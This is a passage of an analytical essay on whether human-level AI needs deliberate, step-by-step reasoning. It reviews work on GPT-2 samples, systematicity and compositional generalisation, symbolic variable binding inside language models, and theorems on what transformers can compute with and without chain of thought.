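Constantin agreed with the debunkers of reason that people are often irrational and rarely think on purpose. But she complained that debunking distracts people from how little anyone understands about deliberate thought. Researchers could already simulate perception and motor learning quite well, so she guessed that deliberate thought was the hard part. She also thought it had "outsize importance" in making human life different from that of other animals, for example by letting people plan for the future.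 She called the essay speculative, and this last claim is hard to test by comparing species, because other animals also lack writing and schools, which could explain part of the difference.

In February 2019 OpenAI published samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Constantin described reading them. They all looked normal when she skimmed, but she found absurdities when she concentrated. In a mock press release, scientists name some unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence the unicorns have four horns. In a fantasy battle, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. A sample about Spanish history, which interested her, was obvious nonsense to her, while one about video games, which didn't interest her, seemed fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers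 "on autopilot".

She had seen something similar when interviewing job applicants. They all seemed bright in conversation, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and those who could hadn't seemed any brighter than the rest. If she is right, an ability can be almost undetectable in an hour's conversation and still determine whether someone can do the job. Several commenters said they could judge intelligence quite well from casual conversation, and she accepted that her experience might be less universal than she had assumed.

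OpenAI had picked the best samples, and Constantin was reporting her own reading, not an experiment. A skimming reader may also be repairing the text without noticing, as people do when they read past a repeated "the". Such a reader accepts the unicorns because they fill the gaps with their own sensible understanding of the world. So the essay is better evidence that people often don't check what they read than that they think like GPT-2 when they aren't concentrating.

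A few days before Constantin's essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had argued that people are pattern matchers too. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 merely blends up the internet. Alexander answered by comparing plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one changes the whole structure. The most careful one keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. In his view, people and GPT-2 both blend what they have taken in, but people blend it more finely.

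Alexander went further in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022). Marcus had published lists of questions that language models got wrong, and Alexander tried them on a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. He also retold interviews that the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria had held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen.

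Alexander concluded that people don't start out with logic. In his account, the brain learns to predict patterns, then patterns among those patterns. In a culture with a strong tradition of abstract thought, some of the upper layers come to resemble formal logic. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether the brain works this way.

One five-year-old is very little evidence, and Luria's peasant may have been reasoning well. When Luria pressed him, he said that someone who hasn't been to a place can't say anything about it based on words. He was applying that general rule to his own case. He seems to have rejected the exercise rather than been unable to do it.

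Even if Alexander is right about the brain, that doesn't support the third premise, because someone whose pattern recognition has developed into logic can still do things that someone without logic can't. Alexander's account fits the learned reasoning view better than the sufficiency view.

### What checking is worth

A little deliberate thought can matter a great deal because mistakes build up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, you do each step by quick recognition with 95 per cent accuracy, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Your chance of getting through is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Now suppose that you check each step and catch four errors in every five. Your accuracy per step rises to 99 per cent and your chance of success to 82 per cent. The difference is even larger for longer tasks:

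| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking (95% accuracy per step) | 36% | 0.6% |
| Checking catches four errors in five (99%) | 82% | 37% |

In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) put the chance of success over *k* steps at roughly *e*^(−*k*ε), where ε is the chance of an error at each step. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore allows about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. With a 5 per cent error rate, the odds of success are better than even for up to 13 steps, and with 1 per cent, for up to 68. The researchers infer that a purely intuitive reasoner, whose error rate is fixed, can't go far beyond its past experience on complex problems, because those take many steps.

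The percentages in the table assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often occur together. Suppose one person in 20 misunderstands the problem and gets every step wrong, while the other 19 get every step right. Accuracy per step is still 95 per cent, but the success rate for the whole task is also 95 per cent. If instead each of the 20 people made exactly one mistake, each at a different step, accuracy per step would be the same but everyone would fail the task. If we drop the independence assumption, the success rate for 20 steps could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent without checking, and from 80 to 99 per cent with checking.

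The checker's independence matters too. Someone who believes that 7 times 8 is 54 will approve that step no matter how often they check it. This is one reason to have another person check. People also judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

But steps can be checked without logic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest testing each proposed step on examples. If a step gives the wrong result in more than a fraction ε of cases, its chance of passing *m* random tests is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. With 100 candidate steps, about 760 tests each are enough to be 95 per cent sure that every step that passes is wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases. Recognition can be a quicker check, as when a proofreader notices that a word looks wrong.

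Someone who thinks pattern recognition corrected by language is enough can therefore accept this arithmetic and say that the checker is recognising patterns too. But the checker can examine a step only if some record of it remains.

### Logic done by recognition

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton proposed that the brain works by settling into an interpretation of what it perceives, and that its basic operations are not logical. To explain how people can do logic at all, they suggested that people turn logical problems into the kind of problems they are good at.

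Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. But if you write one number above the other, you can see the first step, which is to put a 6 below the final 3 and 2. With the 6 on the page, you can see what to do next, and you carry on like this until you reach 281,946. Each step takes a glance, and you don't have to remember the earlier results because they are on the paper.

Rumelhart and his colleagues thought that people solve syllogisms in the same way. If all A are B and no C is B, a person can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, and a third circle for C that touches neither. The drawing shows that no A is C. Many people can reach this conclusion without a pencil, but Rumelhart and his colleagues argued that these people mostly imagine the drawing, a skill they learned from real drawings.

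To show how a network could run through a series of imagined steps, the researchers built one that plays noughts and crosses. It has 67 units: 18 represent the pieces on the board, nine represent the possible moves, and 40 detect patterns along a line, such as two of the opponent's pieces. When the researchers connected two of these networks, so that each one's move became part of the other's input, the pair played a whole game without an external opponent or board.

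This is a modest demonstration, because the researchers designed the pattern detectors themselves and the game is very simple. They called their ideas "highly speculative" and acknowledged that they don't explain how people came up with methods such as column multiplication or using circles for syllogisms. They suggested that inventing such methods might be the highest human intellectual ability, and accepted that it might involve a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out.

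Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, asked how a neural network might follow rules that someone has told it. For example, a driving instructor might tell a learner, "If the engine is racing, change up a gear." On Smolensky's account, the learner's brain stores this sentence as a pattern of activity. When the engine races, part of the pattern becomes active again and memory fills in the rest. The learner then obeys the remembered sentence as if the instructor had just repeated it. Changing gear changes the situation, which brings another rule to mind.

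The driver goes through the rules in sequence because a person can follow only one instruction at a time. Meanwhile, each gear change trains the network. Eventually the sound of the engine directly triggers the gear change, before the driver can begin the slower process of recalling the rule. This would explain why experts stop being conscious of rules they once followed deliberately.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives several reasons to have explicit rules even if intuition ends up faster. Many people can share a rule, and different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it and get the same result. Beginners can also use a rule before they have any experience, and so gain the experience they need. These benefits go mostly to beginners, checkers and society as a whole, so we can infer almost nothing about the value of explicit rules from how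 little time experts spend on them.

Smolensky's theory also predicts that people will be imperfect at logic, since a network that weighs many soft constraints only approximates a hard rule. But he had not built a network that could do everything he described, and he wrote that it was "far from clear" whether such networks were powerful enough for high-level cognitive tasks.

If Rumelhart, Smolensky and their colleagues are right, people reason with the same machinery that they use to recognise things, so designers may not need to build separate machinery for logic into a network. That counts against the design claim. But reasoning can consist of pattern recognition and still be indispensable. Without paper, or a good memory for imagined paper, a person can't multiply 343 by 822. The argument therefore doesn't refute the necessity claim, even as a claim about process, because the person still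 has to go through the steps. A chain of thought helps a language model in roughly the way that paper helps a person. How much a network can do without one is partly a mathematical question.

### Reasoning without the brain's language areas

In Smolensky's account, people follow rules by using their ability to understand sentences. Recent brain research suggests that people can follow rules without this ability. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hope Kean and the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 29 adults. The researchers first located each person's language areas by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, then measured activity in those areas during reasoning.

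In one task, 17 of the participants had to work out a rule from examples, such as the rule that turns the list 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 into 8, 6, 8. Searching for the rule activated the language areas slightly more than applying a known rule did, but the difference in activation between sentences and made-up words was more than four times as large.

In another task, 23 participants judged short arguments. Each began with a rule, such as "If the block is large, it isn't yellow." In an easy argument, the block was large, so it couldn't be yellow. In a harder one, it was yellow, so it couldn't be large. The language areas were active during both because participants had to read the sentences. The harder arguments produced more activity than the easy ones in other areas of the frontal and parietal lobes, but not in the language areas.

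The researchers also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both scored near chance on grammar tests and had trouble telling who did what in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, similar to healthy people their age. Both also scored well above average on a standard test of completing patterns of shapes.

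Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), however, report from their earlier work that patients with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests (*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*). Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so the two abilities can decline together even if neither depends on the other. This is reasonable, and a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other is stronger evidence than a correlation. But there were only two such patients, and neither took a test of pure deduction, because the arguments were in words. Both had also used language for decades before their injuries, so their results can't show whether a person could learn to reason without it.

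These findings weaken the case that reasoning is rare. People were seldom reasoning in inner speech when Hurlburt's beeper went off, but if reasoning doesn't need words, they may have been reasoning more often than their reports suggest.

The findings do less to undermine the idea of correction by language. Kean and colleagues accept that language helps people learn abstract ideas, and that words, digits and diagrams let them record partial results. One of the patients could draw the rule "reverse the numbers" as a diagram. This fits the idea of reasoning with external symbols, and Smolensky had noted that rules need not be in words (a pianist can follow written notes). But it fits less well with his proposal that understanding sentences drives the process.

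A child who hears "a whale is not a fish" needs the brain's language areas to understand the sentence, but may need other parts of the brain to change the concept of a whale and work out that whales must therefore come up for air. If so, on the sufficiency view, a machine must not only understand corrections but also have concepts underlying its language that the corrections change, and be able to draw consequences from those changes.

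Adults' brains have separate areas for language and logic, but this separation might arise through development and learning, so the brain scans don't show that designers would have to build it in. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the separation exists in early childhood, and whether it is an accident of evolution or something any system would need to do both tasks well. They suggest studying artificial neural networks to find out.

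## Can a neural network learn concepts and rules that nobody built in?

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this link between related abilities systematicity, and in 1988 they based on it the best-known argument that neural networks can't explain human thought. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate and defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*.

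Symbols easily explain why someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Suppose the mind stores the first thought as *Loves(John, Mary)*, with a relation and two names in separate slots. It can then form *Loves(Mary, John)* by joining the same three parts in a different order. It can also infer "someone loves Mary" by replacing the first name with "someone", and the same operation works for any other name. A neural network might instead have one pattern of activity for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated one for "Mary loves John", so it could learn either without the other.

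Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks could behave systematically. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer program. They objected that showing a network can behave systematically doesn't explain why people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences. A mind could learn the four as a list and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. For this reason, the survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation.

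Even an engineer who cares only about behaviour would like a reason to expect a system to work on untested sentences. Using symbols doesn't fully guarantee that it will, either. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a designer could write a rule that lets only "John" fill the first slot. Such a system would be needlessly complicated, but it would still be symbolic.

### Percepts, concepts and "for all"

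In *strong ai isn't here yet*, Constantin gave a different reason to doubt that networks could learn what people know, and used it to forecast that human-level AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. She distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data that are similar by some measure, such as all the images whose pixels are close to those of a stick figure. A concept, such as "man", has to stay the same when the data are described differently. For example, a 64 by 64 pixel image is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a 128 by 128 image is a list of 16,384. If "man" meant a region among the shorter lists, the concept would not apply to any of the larger images.

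Constantin thought that nobody knew how to express concepts in a form that machine learning could use. "All men are mortal" requires a concept of "man", because you have to know what counts as a man before you can make a claim about all men. Nobody knew a coherent and general way to assign probabilities to "for all" statements and revise those probabilities. She argued that a neural network is a restricted kind of probability model, and concluded that nobody knew how to make neural networks handle such statements either.

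You can read an ordinary neural network as a simplified probability model. If each weight has a range of possible values, training amounts to finding the most likely ones. These probabilities describe uncertainty about the weights and don't limit what a network with those weights can compute. Similarly, you might be unsure which of two calculators is in a box, even though both do exact arithmetic.

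A network can also handle a "for all" statement without giving it a probability, by taking the statement as input and producing what follows from it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that networks can in principle approximate any function, which would include the function from premises to conclusions. They also tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language model, on syllogisms. For example, given the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", the model had to pick the first conclusion that followed from a list of four. It was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. This was its worst result on six tasks, but a system that couldn't process "all" and "no" would have done far worse.

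The inference from "probability models" to "restricted probability models" is also invalid. It would hold if Constantin had shown that no probability model could do something, but her premise was only that nobody knew how to do it in general, and special cases are often easier. For example, no formula made of arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but *x*⁵ = 32 is easy to solve. Constantin partly accepted this. After a reader told her that one method of updating probabilities provably works in networks without loops, though not in general, she added that neural networks might be a domain where "for all" statements are easier to handle.

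She also set the standard too high by asking for a coherent and general method. People accept most invalid arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a human-level system doesn't have to be coherent.

There is still reason to doubt that networks would learn concepts through training. The result that networks can approximate any function shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Constantin suspected that designers would first have to understand how concepts work. She argued that networks had succeeded with images because their designers already knew a lot about vision, for example that neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to look alike. She compared the hope of getting concepts "by accident" from very large networks to the hope of curing cancer by collecting huge amounts of biological data. Her suspicion is reasonable. It doesn't depend on her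 argument about probability, and experiments can test it.

### What would count as a concept?

In 2017, a forum commenter complained that Constantin hadn't said what result would change her mind, and suggested some candidates. One came from a network that could generate pictures of faces. Researchers averaged its internal numbers for faces with glasses, and did the same for faces without. Applying the difference between the averages to new faces added glasses and left the rest of the face unchanged. Another result came from a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to do that.

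The glasses are more than a cluster of similar pixels, because they change different pixels on different faces. They still don't pass Constantin's test, since the network dealt with only one kind of image. Another commenter thought the reviews network had learned something useful for its own task, and that it was useful elsewhere only by luck, if at all. The first commenter mainly proposed agreeing on tests in advance, so that nobody could redefine "concept" each time a network passed one.

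A blogger who had experimented with neural networks in the early 1990s thought the problem of concepts was already solved well enough. He had heard people argue that deep learning couldn't be close to human-level AI because philosophers had failed for centuries to explain concepts. He thought this asked too much of an explanation, since people want one that uses ordinary words, has no arbitrary-looking numbers and is short enough to keep in mind. A network's version of "chair" has an exact explanation, but it is a sum with perhaps a thousand terms. He was much less sure that networks could combine concepts as flexibly as people do, and guessed that this was still a hard problem.

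### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this kind of combination in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In their test, SCAN, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were good at translation by the standards of the time. When they split the commands randomly between training and testing, the networks made almost no mistakes. In a harder version, the networks trained on many commands with verbs such as "walk" but saw "jump" only by itself, before being tested on commands like "jump twice". Accuracy fell to about 12.5 per cent, according to a later review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019).

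The networks hadn't learned to represent "jump" like the verbs they knew, so they couldn't treat it as one of them. The test may be partly to blame, because a network that has seen a word only in isolation has little evidence that it is a verb. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and João Loula therefore tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks did better on some of these but still did not learn the rules. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues also criticised SCAN in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well.

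These results are now out of date. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard network, but changed its training. The network was a transformer, the attention-based type behind most language models. They generated 100,000 practice problems, each with its own tiny language. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In each problem, the network received some examples and had to interpret new phrases. Since the meanings kept changing, it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Lake and Baroni then stopped updating its weights and tested it on a language whose rules it hadn't met in training.

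On this test, 25 people gave the correct answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. The close match is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in the training at about the rate people make them. The result on the old "jump" problem is stronger evidence. A transformer got 99.27 per cent of the commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22 per cent wrong with a version of the new method. Even with the new method, it failed on every SCAN command that needed a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

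Goodale and Mascarenhas found more failures in a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They tested it on 100 randomly generated phrases in the test language, trying each with every pairing of words and colours. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly under every pairing and got 25 wrong under every pairing. On one phrase, its accuracy was 54 per cent when the new colour was red and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples, as Lake had suggested, raised these figures to 76 and 41 per cent.

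The network could learn a word that meant "repeat five times", but not "nine times" or even "once", because every operation in training had produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn "four times" from its experience of three and five. They suspect people would have no trouble with this, but they didn't test this.

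A person who can repeat something three times and five times can repeat it four times, so this network lacked systematicity in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. It also had only about 1.4 million weights and was trained on just one kind of puzzle. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 50,000 times as many weights and was trained on a large part of the text on the internet.

### Symbols inside language models

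To understand who loves whom, a network needs variable binding, which means linking a role or a name to whatever currently fills it. McCoy and colleagues explain why this is hard for a system that stores everything as lists of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding up its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same list of numbers.

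Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a way round this. Give each role its own list too, say (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiply each number in the word's list by each number in the role's list, which produces a small grid, and then add up the grids. If we leave out the verb, the two sentences look like this:

| | Adding the words | Binding words to roles, then adding |
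|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | 1, 3 / 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | 3, 1 / 1, 2 |

The slash separates the two rows of each grid. You can recover the subject by reading down the first column. For the first sentence, this gives (1, 2), which stands for "cats". Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. Researchers have since looked for variable binding in networks that nobody designed for it.

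*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on word sequences that follow a simple, unstated rule. In a prompt such as "fish lamp fish, cup road cup, pen tree", the next word should be "pen", because the third word repeats the first. Under a second rule, the third word repeats the second. The researchers picked the words at random, so associations between them were no help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues had tested seven-month-old infants on sequences of this kind, and Marcus took the infants' success as evidence that people have machinery for symbols.

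Yang and colleagues traced the model's answer to three groups of attention heads, which work one after another:

1. In the early layers, a head at the last word of each complete example finds the matching word earlier in that example. It copies back the *position* of the match and mostly leaves out the word itself. Both "fish" and "cup" now carry the label "same as the first word", which works like a variable.
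2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt collect these labels from the complete examples and predict the label that should come next.
3. In the later layers, heads use the predicted label to find the right word in the unfinished example, "pen", and pass it to the output.

The researchers tested the first step by comparing "fish lamp fish" with "lamp fish fish". Both end in "fish", which repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. When they moved the early heads' output at "fish" from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other rule. If the heads had carried only the word "fish", the answer would not have changed. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers,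 they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to do as much damage.

This partly answers the demand for an explanation. The model can apply the rule to words it has never seen together because the heads pass on positions, which stay the same whatever words fill them. However, the labels still carried traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might be why a problem's subject matter affects how well language models reason about it, as it does for people. They studied only two very simple rules, and made the swaps on just 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly.

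McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues found similar structure in harder tasks. They fitted an equation of Smolensky's type to GPT-OSS's internal activity on problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the model's representation of each problem with the one from the equation and let the model finish, its accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points on every task.

The researchers could also edit a single part. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. When they subtracted the pattern for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", it usually answered −34, as if the problem had contained an 8 instead of the 3. They could also change roles, such as by moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time on average.

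Another of their experiments comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's test. The researchers left out certain pairings of word and role, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, when they fitted equations to several language models. The equations still described sentences with those pairings much better than they could have if the models had stored each pairing separately. But they had to propose the roles themselves, and the method shows how a model stores a structure but not how it computes with it.

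Other evidence is more mixed. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that language models often bind things by their order. A model told what is in boxes A, B and C finds the contents of box B by looking up the second item. In *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), all mentions of a program variable form a tight cluster inside the model, whatever code surrounds them. That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was being mentioned.

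Smaller models don't always bind reliably. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a test of three models with around a billion weights in use. Each model read where two people live, then had to complete a sentence with the city where one of them lives. One model named the right city 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between the two cities, while the others scored 79 and 91 per cent. The models also used different attention heads for the task, so not every language model has the circuit found in Llama 3.

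### What makes the symbols appear?

Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that the dispute over built-in structure is about whether a learner has to start with particular concepts or theories, or only with general means of acquiring them. Some structure is necessary, because a mind with none couldn't learn anything, and even the strictest behaviourists assumed that animals are born with senses, needs and reflexes. A defender of built-in logic might point out that designers built in attention, which lets a network compare tokens and look things up. But attention is a general means in Buckner's sense, because it contains no rule about which words should match.

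Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether attention is needed. They trained small networks from scratch on the two rules that Yang and colleagues had used. As soon as a network had learned its task, they measured how its activity differed between the rules and added this difference to its activity on new examples. The flip rate is how often this made the network switch to the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule separately from the words.

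| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different words, two rules | 0% |
| 100 different words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, two rules | close to 100% |

Changing the network had much less effect. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. A plain network with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task. These results are direct evidence against Constantin's suspicion that designers would have to understand how concepts work before a network could learn them, at least for concepts as simple as "the same as the first word".

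Li and Webb also produced networks that fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's description by using only 100 words and giving each word only one role in training, as if John always did the loving and Mary was always the one loved. These networks did very well on familiar cases but failed when the researchers swapped the roles. Networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed the same test. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that nothing in a network guarantees systematicity, but a designer doesn't have to build it in as a rule, because enough variety in the data can make a general rule easier to learn than a long list of cases.

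More variety doesn't always help. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all the lengths from two to eight equally common in training, their network generalised worse than before. Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama 3 and applied the rule to new words by a different method. Li and Webb guess that the other two steps need a greater variety of rules.

The data in all these experiments came from people or programs that already followed rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) stress in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that language models learn from the products of symbolic systems, such as grammar, mathematics and computer code. The experiments therefore don't show that a network could invent such systems without examples. But a child also learns language and arithmetic from people who already know them, and AGI only has to do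 what people can do. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people still combine ideas more reliably than networks, but the gap is "smaller than ever before".

The three steps in Llama 3 also have to happen in order, because each uses the result of the one before. They take up early, middle and late layers just to predict the word "pen", so a problem with many more steps could need more layers than the network has.

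## What can a network do without writing out its steps?

Llama 3 70B, the model in which Yang and colleagues traced a simple rule through three groups of attention heads, has 80 layers and uses all of them for every token. A network can do a huge number of calculations at once within a layer, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to happen in a later layer. So the number of layers limits how many operations the network can do in sequence in a single pass.

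Writing out a step raises this limit, because the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all 80 layers. A longer question doesn't raise it, because the network processes all the question's tokens together, and what it works out about one token in layer 10 can reach the other tokens only from layer 11 onwards.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them. You can easily keep track if you write down the order after each swap:

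| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the latest swap, so a model that writes these lines only has to work out one swap at a time. The thousandth line is no harder than the first, but an error on any line would make every later line wrong.

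A model that has to answer in one pass can't do this, but it can use a shortcut that takes fewer than a thousand layers for a thousand swaps. The first two swaps make the rearrangement 2 3 1 4 5, which means the cup from position 2 goes first, the cup from position 3 goes second, and so on. The other two swaps make the rearrangement 4 2 5 1 3. You can work out both at the same time, because you don't need to know which cup is where. You then combine them into 4 3 5 2 1, which turns A B C D E into D C E B A, as in the table.

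With a thousand swaps, the first round of pairing leaves 500 rearrangements, the next leaves 250, and after ten rounds there is only one. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, and each round needs only a fixed number of layers. A network whose depth grows this slowly could therefore track the cups through any number of swaps without writing anything down.

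But this method fails on a long enough series if the number of layers is fixed, so the network would need a better shortcut. With two cups, it only has to count the swaps, because an even number puts the cups back where they started. With three or more cups, the order of the swaps matters too. Mathematicians know how to reduce the problem to a fixed number of rounds of counting for three or four cups, but nobody knows how to do this for five.

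### What the theorems say

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how much it can write before answering. If it has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems that a shallow, highly parallel calculation can solve. If it can write enough steps, it can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

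The formal version uses circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates that each output 0 or 1, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if, for every input length *n*, a circuit of threshold gates can solve it, where the depth stays within a fixed limit and the number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with *n*.

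Let CoT(*t*) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing *t* tokens. The two main results are:

*CoT(0) ⊆ TC⁰*

*CoT(polynomial in n) = P*

The first, which comes from earlier work, means that everything a transformer can do in a single pass lies within TC⁰. The second is an exact match. Merrill and Sabharwal also covered the cases in between:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
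|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About *n* | Any problem of tracking a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The paper identifies no specific problem that a logarithmic number of written steps would help solve, so a model needs to write out many steps to gain much.

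The first half of the proof shows that written steps add this power by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Attention lets it look back through its own text for whatever the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape. The other half, which shows that a polynomial number of passes can't solve problems outside P, is simpler, because an ordinary computer can run each pass of the transformer in polynomial time.

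These results are about idealised transformers, whose attention gives equal weight to every token it selects. But *Let Me Think!* (2025) states a similar limit for ordinary attention, which is that a function in TC⁰ can approximate its output almost perfectly.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved related results in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Such circuits provably can't tell whether a long list contains an odd number of 1s, so these transformers couldn't keep track of even two cups. But with *T* written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In experiments, written steps also greatly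 improved transformers' accuracy at combining rearrangements, the general form of the cup problem, especially when the networks had few layers.

The limit for five cups depends on an unproved assumption. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and in the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log *n*. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can track five cups through every possible series of swaps in a single pass. Almost all experts think they are different, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that TC⁰ differs from P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, still says only that the larger classes are "believed to be" more powerful.

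The same kind of limit applies to logic. Merrill and Sabharwal's list includes Horn satisfiability, which is closely related to working out what follows from some facts and a set of rules like "if A and B, then C". This kind of deduction is a simple version of what Cyc's inference engine does, and it is among the hardest problems in P. So unless TC⁰ equals P, no transformer can do it in one pass for rule sets of every size, but one that writes enough steps can. This is probably the best mathematical argument for the necessity claim, though people never have to deal with rule sets of every size.

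### Problems of human size

The theorems are about inputs that can grow without limit. For any given maximum length, some network with a fixed number of layers can handle every input up to that length. If each round of pairing takes four layers, an 80-layer network could do 20 rounds, which is enough for about a million swaps. At one swap a second, that would take more than eleven days. No human job requires tracking swaps for that long, so the theorems don't show that a single pass is too shallow for anything people do.

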